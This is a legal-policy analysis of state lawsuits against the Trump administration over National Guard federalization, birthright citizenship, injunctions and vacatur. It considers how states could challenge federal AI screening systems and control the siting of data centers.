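On 7 June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump ordered 2,000 members of California's Guard into federal service for 60 days. The troops arrived the next day, and a second order added 2,000 more on 9 June, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that this was the first time since 1965 that a president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission. Trump also sent about 700 Marines.

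California sued on 9 June. Three days later, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that none of Section 12406's conditions existed and ordered Trump to return control of the troops to Newsom. A Ninth Circuit panel suspended his order the same day and extended the suspension on 19 June in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). All three judges agreed that Trump would probably win under the third condition.

The panel rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's decision. But it read *Martin* as requiring great deference and borrowed the idea of a range of honest judgment from *Sterling*. The judges thought it was enough that protesters had thrown concrete at officers and used dumpsters as a battering ram against a federal building. They also held that Newsom had no veto. Under Section 12406, orders go "through the governors", and the administration had sent its order to the general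 who runs California's Guard. The panel thought that was probably sufficient, and that Congress would have said so if it had meant to let governors refuse.

Another part of the case concerned what the troops did in Los Angeles. After a three-day trial in August, Breyer ruled that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using soldiers to set up security perimeters, block traffic and control crowds. The administration appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended that ruling too. Limits on what troops may do could matter even when a president has lawfully taken command. If soldiers surround a block while immigration agents use an AI system to choose which houses to enter, the government can say the soldiers are only protecting the agents. Under Breyer's ruling, much of that work counts as law enforcement.

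The administration extended the deployment in August and again in October, when only about 300 troops remained. On 10 December Breyer ruled that conditions in Los Angeles had long been calm and that local police could handle any protests. JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) explains that this decision concerned the extensions, not the June order at issue in the earlier appeal. On 12 December the Ninth Circuit suspended the part of his decision that returned the troops to Newsom, but not the part that stopped Trump from deploying them in Los Angeles.

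### Oregon and Illinois

In late September 2025 the administration federalized 200 members of Oregon's Guard for 60 days to protect an immigration building in Portland. Judge Karin Immergut blocked the order on 4 October, finding that the recent protests there had been small. The administration responded by sending some of the California troops it already controlled. Immergut then barred it from deploying any state's federalized Guard in Oregon.

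A panel of the Ninth Circuit (2025) suspended Immergut's first order on 20 October, partly because it felt bound by what the California panel had said about deference. It also relied on the government's claim that Portland had tied up nearly a quarter of the officers who guard federal buildings. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* reports that the Justice Department later admitted some of its data were false. Judge Jay Bybee, a conservative, urged his colleagues to reconsider the case and wrote that there was "no greater threat to the sovereignty of the states" than federal control of their domestic affairs. The court agreed to rehear the case, which canceled the panel's decision. Immergut issued a permanent injunction in November after a trial.

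The episode shows a weakness in deferential review. A judge who asks only whether the president's account is plausible relies on officials to describe events accurately, and may have to rule within days. The problem would be worse if the account came from an AI system that scored a city's risk of unrest, because the state could not dispute the score without seeing how the system reached it.

Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard on 4 October, and members of the Texas Guard the next day for duty in Chicago. Texas's governor supported the deployment, but the Texans needed federal status because Illinois had not invited them. ACLU of Illinois (2025) puts the two groups at 500 in all. On 9 October Judge April Perry blocked both the federalization and the deployment. The federal appeals court in Chicago let the troops remain in federal service but continued to block their deployment.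 It doubted that the government had enough evidence even under a deferential standard.

### What "regular forces" means

The government asked the Supreme Court to lift what remained of Perry's order. Until then, both sides in the appeal had assumed that the "regular forces" in Section 12406 were federal civilian officers, such as immigration agents. On that reading, a president could call up the Guard whenever agents had too much trouble doing their work. A Georgetown law professor had argued, as Perry had held, that the phrase meant the regular military. The justices asked the parties to address the point.

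In *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court majority thought that "regular forces" in the law on calling up the National Guard probably means the regular military. On that reading, a president can use the law's third condition only if he is unable to execute the laws with the regular military. The majority reasoned that this condition applies only where the military could legally execute the laws. The Posse Comitatus Act usually makes that illegal, so the president must first identify a statute or constitutional power that allows soldiers to enforce the law, which Trump had not done.

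The president relied instead on the protective power, an inherent power to use troops to protect federal officers and property. But the government has long maintained that such protection is not "executing the laws," and so doesn't violate the Posse Comitatus Act. The Court said that if so, protection can't count as executing the laws under Section 12406 either.

This leaves little use for the third condition, because a president who can lawfully enforce the law with regular soldiers will usually have invoked the Insurrection Act, which already lets him call up the Guard. The first two conditions, invasion and rebellion, don't mention the regular forces, so the ruling does not narrow them directly. The decision was an emergency order about what the law "likely" means, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh expected lower courts to treat it as precedent in similar cases until the Court said otherwise.

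### Why four justices objected

Kavanaugh agreed with the result but thought the Court had gone too far. He accepted its definition of regular forces and would have stopped there, because Trump had not yet determined that the military was unable to do the job. He imagined a mob about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and regular soldiers too far away. Under the Court's reading, the president apparently could not use Section 12406 to federalize the nearest Guard units just to protect the judges.

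Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, complained that Illinois had given up the argument on which it won. He also thought the majority had added words to the statute. A president may be "unable" to use soldiers because the law forbids it, just as a man with a suspended license is "unable" to drive to work even though he knows how. Alito also found it odd that, under the ruling, properly federalized Guard members could apparently arrest immigrants but not stand guard outside a federal building, although Americans have generally been more comfortable with soldiers as guards than as police.

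He would also have given Trump's judgment more weight, because the Court has never overruled *Martin*. And he doubted that the Posse Comitatus Act applies to federalized Guard units, since it lists the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force but not the Guard. If he is right about that, Guard members in federal service could do police work that regular soldiers cannot, and Breyer's trial ruling would be wrong as applied to them.

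Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately. He would have decided the case on the assumption that "regular forces" meant civilian officers, and left the larger questions for a case with fuller arguments. One of those questions was when, if ever, the Constitution lets the government use professional soldiers for police work inside the United States.

Alito's account of the facts is a serious part of the federal case. He wrote that more than 30 federal officers had been injured in the Chicago area by early October. After drivers boxed in and rammed a vehicle carrying Border Patrol agents, a Chicago police dispatcher announced that no units would respond. Broadview's police did not answer three calls for help from immigration officers.

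A state has a constitutional right to withhold its police from federal programs, but using that right can strengthen the president's argument for deploying troops. If the state tells a judge that its officers are able to keep order, the president can reply, as Alito did, that they aren't willing to. A governor who wants to keep command of the Guard would therefore do well to make sure that local police protect federal agents from assault as they would anyone else, even if she refuses to help with immigration arrests.

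### The withdrawal and the ruling of October 2026

On 31 December 2025 the administration stopped arguing that it should keep control of California's Guard while the appeal continued. The Ninth Circuit then lifted its suspension and Newsom regained command, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025). The same day Trump said he was abandoning the deployments in Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland for now. "We will come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form," he wrote, according to Techdirt's *Appeals Court Tells Trump California National Guard Members Are No Longer His*.

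The administration asked to drop the original California appeal. The panel refused because it had already heard argument and begun preparing a decision, and it did not want to let parties avoid an unfavorable precedent by withdrawing at the last moment. It did not accuse the government of doing this deliberately.

On 23 October 2026 the panel ruled 2–1 against Trump. The same three judges had unanimously let him keep the troops in June 2025. Judge Eric Miller, a Trump appointee, and Judge Jennifer Sung formed the majority, which affirmed Breyer's June 2025 order against the original federalization. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) notes that the panel let the government withdraw a separate appeal over the later extensions, so the ruling did not decide that dispute. It also did not decide what the troops could lawfully do in Los Angeles.

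Under the third condition, Sung followed *Trump v. Illinois*. The ruling adds more on rebellion, which the majority defined as a violent, armed, organized and open uprising against the government as a whole. The majority found nothing close to that in Los Angeles. The administration had offered looser definitions that could have covered almost any resistance to federal authority, including peaceful protest. The judges allowed Trump a range of honest judgment, but his claim of a rebellion still failed. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomes this as a sign that presidents should get only limited deference, though he says the ruling has little immediate effect because the troops had already left.

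The majority also held that the president violated California's Tenth Amendment rights by unlawfully taking control of its Guard. This gives a state a constitutional claim in addition to the claim that the president exceeded his statutory authority. But *Perpich* suggests that the constitutional claim would probably disappear if Congress passed a law allowing such a call-up.

Judge Mark Bennett, who had written the April opinion against California's identification rule for federal agents, dissented. He thought the panel should have let the government drop its appeal, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. He saw no need for a broad constitutional ruling after the Supreme Court's decision in the Illinois case.

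The decision binds future Ninth Circuit panels. The government has until 21 January 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to review it, or longer if it gets an extension or first asks the appeals court to rehear the case.

### How long the troops served

California won its first order five days after Trump took its troops. It regained command 202 days after that order.

| Event in the California case | Date | Days since federalization |
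|---|---|---|
| Breyer orders Trump to return the troops | 12 June 2025 | 5 |
| Appeals panel lets Trump keep them | 19 June 2025 | 12 |
| Trump's original 60-day order runs out | 6 August 2025 | 60 |
| Breyer finds a violation of the Posse Comitatus Act | 2 September 2025 | 87 |
| The full appeals court declines to reconsider the stay | 22 October 2025 | 137 |
| Breyer rules against the extensions | 10 December 2025 | 186 |
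| Supreme Court decides *Trump v. Illinois* | 23 December 2025 | 199 |
| Newsom regains command | 31 December 2025 | 207 |
| Appeals panel upholds the June 2025 order | 23 October 2026 | 503 |

Most of the troops had gone home before any higher court ruled for California, their number having fallen from 4,000 to about 300. If Trump's aim was to get through the June protests, he achieved it. A president could likewise use troops to guard agents during a few weeks of arrests, and a later ruling would not undo the arrests.

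Illinois did much better. Perry blocked the deployment five days after Trump federalized the state's troops, and her block survived every appeal. The Supreme Court ruled 80 days after the federalization, but the troops were off Chicago's streets for nearly all of that time. Both states eventually won on the meaning of the same statute. They fared differently because the first appeals panel suspended the trial judge's order in the other state but not in Illinois, which depended partly on which judges heard each case.

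### The Insurrection Act and regular soldiers

Kavanaugh pointed out that *Trump v. Illinois* did not limit the Insurrection Act. The act would give Trump the legal authority he lacked under Section 12406, and its wording is more favorable to a president. Section 12406 applies when the president "is" unable to execute the laws, whereas one part of the Insurrection Act applies when he "considers" that obstruction has made enforcement through the courts impracticable, which sounds more like a matter for his judgment.

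The majority in *Trump v. Illinois* expressly declined to say whether courts can review such findings. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that a court can't settle how far to defer without examining how Congress wrote and changed the act over time. A president would cite *Martin*, and a state would cite *Sterling*. Even under a deferential standard, a state could argue that ordinary enforcement is not impracticable because courts are open and arrests are continuing. That argument would have been good in Los Angeles in autumn 2025, when the city was calm, but weaker during the violence that June.

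McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, considers the present statutes outdated and open to abuse, and proposes replacing them with a single modern law with enforceable limits and judicial review. A president would probably veto a law that narrowed his powers, so this reform may have to wait for a president who wants to limit the office.

A president could also send regular soldiers, since the protective power does not depend on Section 12406. Kavanaugh warned that the ruling might lead presidents to use them more often in place of the Guard. This would be worse for a governor in one respect, because she has no command over Marines to lose and so could not make the Tenth Amendment argument that California won in October 2026. She would have to show that the soldiers were enforcing the law and not merely protecting officers, as California tried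 to do at its Posse Comitatus trial.

The Supreme Court has not decided how far the protective power reaches. Just Security argues that the reasoning in *Trump v. Illinois* creates new obstacles to both routes, even though the Court left them open. The majority called the circumstances in which soldiers may lawfully enforce the law "exceptional." A president who justifies a deployment by saying the troops only protect will find it harder to defend them when they search a house or detain someone.

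### Governors who lend their troops

A president doesn't need either power if a governor agrees to help. In Washington, D.C., where the president always commands the local Guard, he has added units from states whose governors cooperate. Nearly 3,100 Guard members were there in early November 2026, but only 514 were from the District's own Guard. Georgia had sent more than 500, according to the Associated Press' *Hegseth allows National Guard to boost DC patrols with military vehicles*.

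New orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let these troops use marked patrol cars and carry rifles on some operations against gangs and drugs. Hegseth is also providing six analysts to analyze drug distribution, which shows that the Guard can supply office staff as well as patrols. If one state refused to let its analysts run searches for a federal AI system, another state's Guard might provide replacements.

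The Pentagon has extended the National Guard's mission in the District of Columbia until 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends. Frudd (2026), in *Hegseth Authorizes National Guard To Use Military Vehicles, Boats, Patrol Cars*, reports that a federal judge ruled against the deployment in November 2025, but an appeals court let the troops stay during the appeal. At a hearing on 14 October 2026, the government relied on an 1889 law governing the District's militia, and the District's lawyer answered that it allows deployments only in limited circumstances. The rulings on Section 12406 don't settle that dispute.

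A president would find it much harder to send troops lent by a governor into an unwilling state than into the District, which is not a state. A governor's authority over her troops probably ends at her border unless the other state invites them. That is why the Texas Guard troops sent to Chicago had to be in federal service. If a president can't federalize them, Illinois has a good argument for keeping them out.

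A governor who agrees to a deployment must also comply with state law. Tennessee's governor supported a deployment in Memphis, but a state judge ruled in November 2025 that he had probably exceeded his powers. The ruling did not take effect while the state appealed. State legislatures can therefore decide in advance whether governors may lend troops for policing, or require legislative approval for missions outside the state. Neither limit would prevent the president from lawfully federalizing the Guard.

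Troops that states lend might also do more than stand guard. Tubman (2026) reports in *DHS memo shows Trump administration explored using National Guard in immigration enforcement* that the Department of Homeland Security explored using Guard members as immigration officers, and that legal experts say no court has tested the theory. If a court accepted it, cooperative states could directly ease the shortage of agents, though mostly within their own borders.

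In a November 2026 interview, reported in Mynet's *Trump'tan Ulusal Muhafız tehdidi! Canlı yayında açıkladı*, Trump said that a governor or mayor has to invite the Guard, and recalled that he had acted in Memphis and New Orleans after the governors called. But when the host asked about cities whose mayors did not want to work with him, he said there would come a point when he would send troops if necessary. After the Democrats' gains in the midterms, fewer governors are likely to invite the Guard.

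## Suits by states against the federal government, and what courts can order

When California and Illinois sued over the National Guard, they could easily show how they were harmed, because the president had taken command of their own troops. A state that objects to a federal AI system may struggle to show that it has standing to sue, because the system mostly affects people and not the state itself. If the state wins, the judge's order may protect only the states that sued, and a higher court may suspend it within days.

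### What a state must show to sue

Like anyone who sues in federal court, a state challenging a president's action must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. States usually rely on injuries to their own money, property or power to govern. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), six Republican-led states challenged President Joe Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. Missouri had set up a public corporation to service student loans, and the plan would have cost the corporation about $44 million a year in fees. The Supreme Court treated that loss as Missouri's own, so the state had standing and the case could proceed.

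A state normally can't sue the federal government over an injury to its residents alone. States can sue companies on their residents' behalf, but the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923) that they can't do this against the federal government. It reasoned that a state's residents are also citizens of the United States, and that the federal government represents them in that capacity. If a federal AI system wrongly marks a Californian as a fraudster, she can sue, but California has to show that the mistake harmed the state itself.

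In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Climate change harms nearly everyone, and American cars cause only a small part of it, so a private plaintiff might well have lost on standing. But Massachusetts owned coastal land that it was losing to rising seas. Five justices let it sue, partly because of that land and partly because Congress had created a right to challenge such refusals. They added that states deserve "special solicitude" when courts assess standing. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, finding nothing in the statute that favored states over other plaintiffs.

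The Court was much less willing to grant standing in *United States v. Texas* (2023). The Biden administration had told immigration agents to concentrate on arresting people who threatened national security, public safety or the border. Texas and Louisiana argued that they would have to spend more on jails, schools and health care for people agents did not arrest. The trial judge agreed about the costs, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the states lacked standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that courts have traditionally not let anyone sue to make the government arrest or prosecute someone else. He also warned that almost any federal policy affects state budgets indirectly, and that such effects make a weaker case for standing.

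A state therefore can't sue because an AI system leads federal agents to arrest too few people. If the system leads them to arrest too many, Kavanaugh's main argument doesn't apply, but the state still needs an injury of its own. A state would have a stronger case against a system that decides who gets benefits, because a state that must recheck thousands of files has to pay staff to do it.

Informal pressure on companies is especially hard to challenge. Missouri and Louisiana sued over federal officials' efforts to get social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the states lacked standing, partly because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts. A state that suspected a president of pressuring an AI company would have the same trouble unless it could find out what officials had asked for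 and what the company did as a result.

### *Trump v. CASA*

On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop recognizing some children born in the United States as citizens. The order covered those whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily and whose fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. States, organizations and expectant parents sued. Three federal judges found the order unconstitutional and issued universal injunctions, which stopped the government from applying it to anyone (Manes 2025, *SCOTUS Grants Government Partial Stay in Birthright Citizenship Case*).

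The government then asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions, but not to decide whether the order was lawful, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025). On 27 June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, six justices agreed to narrow them. The question was whether Congress had given federal courts the power to issue universal injunctions.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett based her answer on the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave the new federal courts jurisdiction over suits "in equity," the branch of English law that dealt with orders to act or refrain from acting. She read the act as authorizing the kinds of orders that courts of equity issued at the time, and wrote that "nothing like a universal injunction was available at the founding." The closest early equivalent she found, the bill of peace, settled a dispute for a whole group but also bound everyone in it, and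 it developed into the modern class action.

A judge can still give complete relief to whoever sued, even if this happens to help others. Barrett's example was a man who plays loud music at night. If one neighbor wins an order to turn it off, the whole street benefits, but only that neighbor can go back to court to enforce the order.

Congress could override the ruling because it interprets a statute. In E&E News' *Supreme Court takes aim at nationwide injunctions*, law professor Suzette Malveaux points out that Barrett did not call such injunctions unconstitutional.

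Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that equity had always adapted to new kinds of wrong. She also objected to the government's tactics, because under the majority's rule a president could lose every case about an order, decline to appeal on the merits, and keep applying the order to everyone who had not sued. Jackson added in a separate opinion that the rule let the executive violate the constitutional rights of people who lacked a lawyer or the means to hire one.

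But the majority was responding to a real problem. A challenger used to need only one sympathetic judge out of several hundred to block a policy nationwide, so the government had to win in every court to keep the policy in force. Texas exploited this against Democratic presidents before California used it against Trump, and the Court noted that administrations of both parties had asked it to step in.

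*CASA* didn't decide whether Trump's order was constitutional, whether the states needed a nationwide order to get complete relief themselves, or whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's action for everybody. Justice Samuel Alito warned that judges might in effect bring back universal injunctions by using loose standards for class actions or state standing.

### What complete relief has meant for states

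The states told the lower courts that an injunction covering only their own territory would not protect them, because families move. A baby born in a state that hadn't sued might soon need health care or foster care in one that had. That state would then lose federal money for a child whom the federal government did not recognize as a citizen, and would have to build a system for checking the status of every newcomer.

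Judges accepted this argument. The Ninth Circuit upheld a universal injunction for four western and midwestern states in July 2025. Just Security reports that a judge in Massachusetts then kept his nationwide injunction because he found that nothing less would protect the states in his case from injury. On 3 October the federal appeals court in Boston agreed, finding that the states had standing and that the injunction was meant to give them complete relief, not to help non-parties, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *O. Doe v. Trump*.

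Courts can divide money by state much more easily than citizenship. In April 2025 the Education Department told more than 200 recipients of school mental health grants that their funding would end early. Sixteen states sued. By January 2026, 138 recipients still had their money, but a Kentucky cooperative that had hired counselors for nine school districts did not, because Kentucky hadn't joined the suit. In *The Stark Divide in the States Recouping K-12 Grants* (Stone, 2026), Jim Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, says that states that don't sue won't get any money.

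Orders like that one reduce the free-rider problem, because local schools now lose money when a Republican attorney general stays out of a case. Even so, Stone reports that no Republican attorney general had joined any of the multistate education suits.

### Class actions and the end of the birthright case

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge has to certify the class by finding, among other things, that its members share a common legal question and that the named plaintiffs will represent them fairly. States are poorly suited to represent such a class because they generally can't assert their residents' rights against the federal government, so a class action usually needs individual plaintiffs with their own lawyers.

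Two weeks after *CASA*, Judge Joseph Laplante of New Hampshire certified a class of the children whom Trump's order covered and barred the government from applying the order to them. He gave the government seven days to appeal. The government didn't appeal in that time, and the injunction took effect on 17 July 2025.

The Supreme Court took up that case before any appeals court had decided it, heard argument on 1 April 2026, and ruled 6–3 against Trump on 30 June. Chief Justice Roberts held that the children of parents who are in the country unlawfully or temporarily "are citizens at birth" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*). Four justices joined his opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara*.

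States sued the day after Trump signed his order on birthright citizenship, and their injunctions helped keep it from taking effect. But a class of babies and expecting parents won the case that finally defeated it (Democracy Docket, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's attempt to eliminate birthright citizenship*). A state that wants to protect people in every state may do well to help private lawyers prepare a class action alongside its own suit.

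### Vacatur

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Courts have long read this to allow vacatur, which cancels the action for everyone, so a court does not have to decide whom its order protects.

The Justice Department has argued that "set aside" means only that a court should disregard the action in the case before it. Justice Neil Gorsuch expressed similar doubts in *United States v. Texas*, but Kavanaugh defended vacatur at length a year later. If the department's reading prevailed, states would lose their simplest way to get nationwide relief.

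Vacatur has other limits. Courts can vacate only agency actions, so states must wait for an agency to carry out an executive order. The agency must also have made a final decision with legal consequences. Officials who start using new software without publishing a rule may claim that they haven't made such a decision.

### Twelve states against a federal AI system

Suppose a federal agency uses an AI system to check the citizenship of everyone on Medicaid. When the system marks someone as a probable noncitizen, the federal government stops paying its share of her care and gives her address to immigration agents. Twelve states sue and prove that the agency adopted the system unlawfully. They have standing because they must replace the lost federal money or pay staff to correct the system's mistakes.

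A citizen whom the system has marked by mistake lives in Illinois, one of the twelve states, and works in Indiana, which is not one of them. Whether a court order protects her in Indiana depends on the order's terms.

| What the court orders | At home in Illinois | At work in Indiana | After she moves to Indiana | Her colleague, a lifelong Indiana resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the system inside the twelve states | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
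| No use on residents of the twelve states | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| No use anywhere, as complete relief for the states | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| No use on a class of everyone the system screens | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Vacatur of the decision to use it | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |

Under the narrowest order, agents could stop her in the parking lot at work. The second order protects her when she crosses the state line for the day, but that protection ends when she moves. It also requires the agency to know who lives in the twelve states. Addresses go out of date, and the obvious way to keep them current is to give the agency more of the data that the states are trying to protect.

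To get the third order, the states would argue, as in the birthright case, that people move. The colleague might move to Illinois next month and arrive with a false mark on his record and no federal funding. The government would offer to erase the mark for anyone who moved to one of the twelve states. If its engineers could show that this worked, the states would have complete relief and the judge would have no reason to protect Indiana. The breadth of the order could therefore depend on how the software stores its results.

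A class action avoids that argument, but a federal statute bars every court except the Supreme Court from blocking the operation of certain immigration arrest and deportation laws for a whole group. A judge who restored the Medicaid money might still have to let the agency keep sending addresses to agents. Government lawyers would raise the same statute against the states' own injunction.

Vacatur gives everyone the same protection, but that protection may not last, because an agency that lost for explaining its decision badly could write a better explanation and start again. None of these orders would necessarily make the agency delete a model it had trained on the twelve states' records, so the states would have to ask for that separately.

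### Stays and the claims court

A higher court can suspend an injunction that a state has won before the case is over. In 2025 a judge ordered the Education Department to take back nearly 1,400 employees it had dismissed, in a case that states had helped bring. The Supreme Court suspended the order in July without explaining why. If the states eventually win, many of those employees will have found other jobs by then.

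The Court has also moved some disputes about money to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, which can award damages but generally can't order an agency to restart a program. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), eight states had persuaded a judge to restore canceled grants for training teachers. Five justices suspended that order on 4 April because they thought the states were probably trying to enforce a contractual promise to pay, and Congress has assigned most such claims to the Court of Federal Claims. A state in this position might have to close its program and collect the money years later.

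*NIH v. American Public Health Association* (2025) divided such cases between two courts. A judge had rejected both the cancellation of hundreds of medical research grants and the guidance behind it. Eight justices split evenly over whether to suspend all of his ruling or none of it, so Justice Barrett's vote decided the case. She thought the challenge to the guidance belonged in an ordinary district court but the claims over canceled grants belonged in the claims court.

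This creates a problem for states because another statute bars the claims court from hearing a case if the same plaintiff already has a suit about the same facts pending in another court. A state that wants to overturn the policy and recover its money has to plan carefully which suit to file first.

The problem would be less serious in most disputes over AI. A state that wants to stop an agency from copying its records or using a screening system isn't asking for money. Even where money is involved, as with the broadband funds that states could lose under Trump's order on state AI laws, a state can challenge the funding condition before the agency cancels a grant.

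Emergency rulings can also go against the president. In October 2026 the Justice Department sued California to make it segregate more than 20,000 registered voters the department believed were noncitizens. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases* says the state had received an ultimatum to do so within 48 hours of getting the names. The department lost in the district court and twice on appeal. Just before the November election, the Supreme Court rejected its request to hold back those voters' mail ballots, with no recorded dissent and without asking California to respond.

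Talking Points Memo's *Trump Waylaid by Amazing Series of Court Setbacks on Election Eve* (2026) reports that a department lawyer had conceded in a separate case that the list had a "high error rate." States challenging an AI screening system would want a similar admission, and they would probably need access to the system's test results to get it.

### Slow and partial compliance

Agencies that resist a court order usually comply slowly or find another reason to do what the judge has stopped, and seldom announce that they will disobey. In January 2025, a budget office memorandum paused most federal grants and loans, and 23 plaintiffs, nearly all of them states, sued the next day. Judge John McConnell ordered the money released. Ten days later he found that agencies were still holding some of it back, and in April he found that the federal disaster agency was delaying payments to states through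 a slow manual review. An appeals court largely upheld his injunction in March 2026, according to Phoenix New Times' *The latest with all 41 lawsuits Kris Mayes has filed against Trump*.

Officials also looked for ways around the rulings on disaster grants and on the Guard in Portland.

A state can ask the judge to enforce an order, set deadlines or question officials under oath. The judge can also hold federal officials in contempt, but judges rarely fine or jail them, and the marshals who would carry out an arrest work for the Justice Department. In the grant cases, the states knew about violations because the money didn't arrive. A state would find it much harder to notice that an agency was still running the state's residents through a forbidden AI system, so it should ask that the original order require search logs and outside inspections.

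### The record since January 2025

Paul Nolette, a political scientist who keeps a database of these cases, counted nearly 100 suits by groups of states against the federal government between January 2025 and spring 2026. Most were still in progress. The hundredth suit of Trump's first term came in its fourth year, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Versus Trump*.

The broadest tally of results comes from the Progressive State Leaders Committee, whose website listed 136 cases, 87 rulings and 71 wins in September 2026, including cases that one state brought alone. The committee is an arm of the Democratic Attorneys General Association, according to the association's *Democratic AGs File 50th Lawsuit Challenging the Trump Administration's Lawlessness* (2025), so it isn't a neutral source. Its figures don't show how many of the wins a higher court later suspended.

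Reporters have made narrower counts for single states. The Colorado Sun (2025) has kept an updated list of suits by Colorado's attorney general, sorted by whether the challenged policy is currently blocked. Nearly all of these suits were filed jointly with other states. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois vs. Trump* (2026) is a similar count for Illinois.

| Count | Date | Suits | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
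| Progressive State Leaders Committee | September 2026 | 136 | 71 wins in 87 rulings |
| The Colorado Sun | 17 June 2026 | 66 | 36 policies at least partly blocked, 8 not blocked, 22 undecided |
| Capitol News Illinois | Late January 2026 | 51 | Some relief in more than half; 2 dismissed |

The states won 82 percent of rulings by both the committee's figures and Colorado's. That agreement is reassuring because journalists compiled one of the lists, but the lists share many cases. Colorado's list also gives some idea of how often stays matter. States had won in district court against at least three of the eight policies that were not blocked, including the canceled teacher-training grants and the Education Department dismissals, before the Supreme Court intervened.

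Most of these wins are also provisional. Of Illinois's wins, 18 were preliminary injunctions or restraining orders. In more than a dozen others, the state had won a final ruling or the administration had backed down.

States seem to do better than other challengers. Just Security's tracker, which covers suits by all kinds of plaintiffs, passed 1,000 cases in November 2026 (Goodman (2026), *Milestone Crossed*). Plaintiffs had won some relief in 66 percent of the cases with a ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (2026). Attorneys general can choose their cases and where to file them, which may explain much of the difference.

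The administration has done better in higher courts. Bayles (2026), *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals*, reports a Law360 review of more than 400 suits, which found that the administration lost nearly twice as often as it won in its first year but improved on appeal. In January 2026 the White House claimed "well over 20 Supreme Court victories" and blamed its defeats on activist judges, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada has prevailed in most of its 40 lawsuits against Trump administration*.

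Some lawyers who have worked in state government think states sue too often. Doug Peterson, a Republican who was Nebraska's attorney general when it led the student debt case, told Bloomberg Government that such a volume of suits "probably overextends the merit." Nolette said that states often sue to delay a policy until their own party might win the presidency. Such delay can be a useful check on an abusive AI program, but it can also hold up a lawful one that voters chose.

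The 2026 elections will change how much *CASA* matters. Democratic attorneys general will soon serve states with about seven in ten Americans, according to NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026). If all of them joined a suit, even an order limited to their states' residents would cover most of the country, and an agency might decide that a screening system wasn't worth running just for everyone else. If it kept the system, the people still subject to it would live mainly in states whose attorneys general support the president, and would have to find their own lawyers.

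## Land, electricity and water for data centers

AI systems run on computers in data centers, and nobody can build a large data center on private land without permission from state or local officials. This gives states some control over the physical infrastructure for AI, which a court order forbidding an agency to use an AI system leaves in place. That control doesn't depend on standing or on the breadth of an injunction. However, if one state refuses a project, the developer can take it to another state or to land that the president controls.

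### The approvals a large site needs

A data center that drew one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) all year would use about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. State or local officials grant most of the approvals its developer might need.

| Approval | Who usually grants it | Federal role |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | Usually none on private land |
| Electricity service | Local utility, on terms the state commission approves | Controls access to interstate transmission |
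| On-site power plant | State siting agency or local government | Licenses commercial nuclear reactors |
| New transmission line | State commission | Can approve some lines that states refuse |
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | State or local air agency | Sets minimum standards |
| Water supply | State water agency or local utility | Issues permits for work that fills wetlands |

These officials don't have equal freedom to refuse. A city council can decline to rezone farmland because residents fear the noise, and courts will usually accept that. An air agency generally has to issue a permit to a plant that meets the standards, so it can delay a project more easily than stop it. Control over water varies by state. In much of the West, a developer can buy an existing water right from a farmer, while Texas landowners own the groundwater beneath their land and local conservation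 districts are their main regulators. A closed cooling system reuses its water and so needs much less of it, though it usually needs more electricity.

### How the Federal Power Act divides control

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and transmission in interstate commerce, while states regulate retail sales, local distribution and power plants. This division grew out of a dispute in the 1920s, when a Rhode Island utility was selling power at a loss to a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts. Rhode Island's regulator raised the price, but in 1927 the Supreme Court held that a state could not regulate a wholesale sale across state lines. No federal agency had that power either, until Congress passed the Federal Power Act of 1935.

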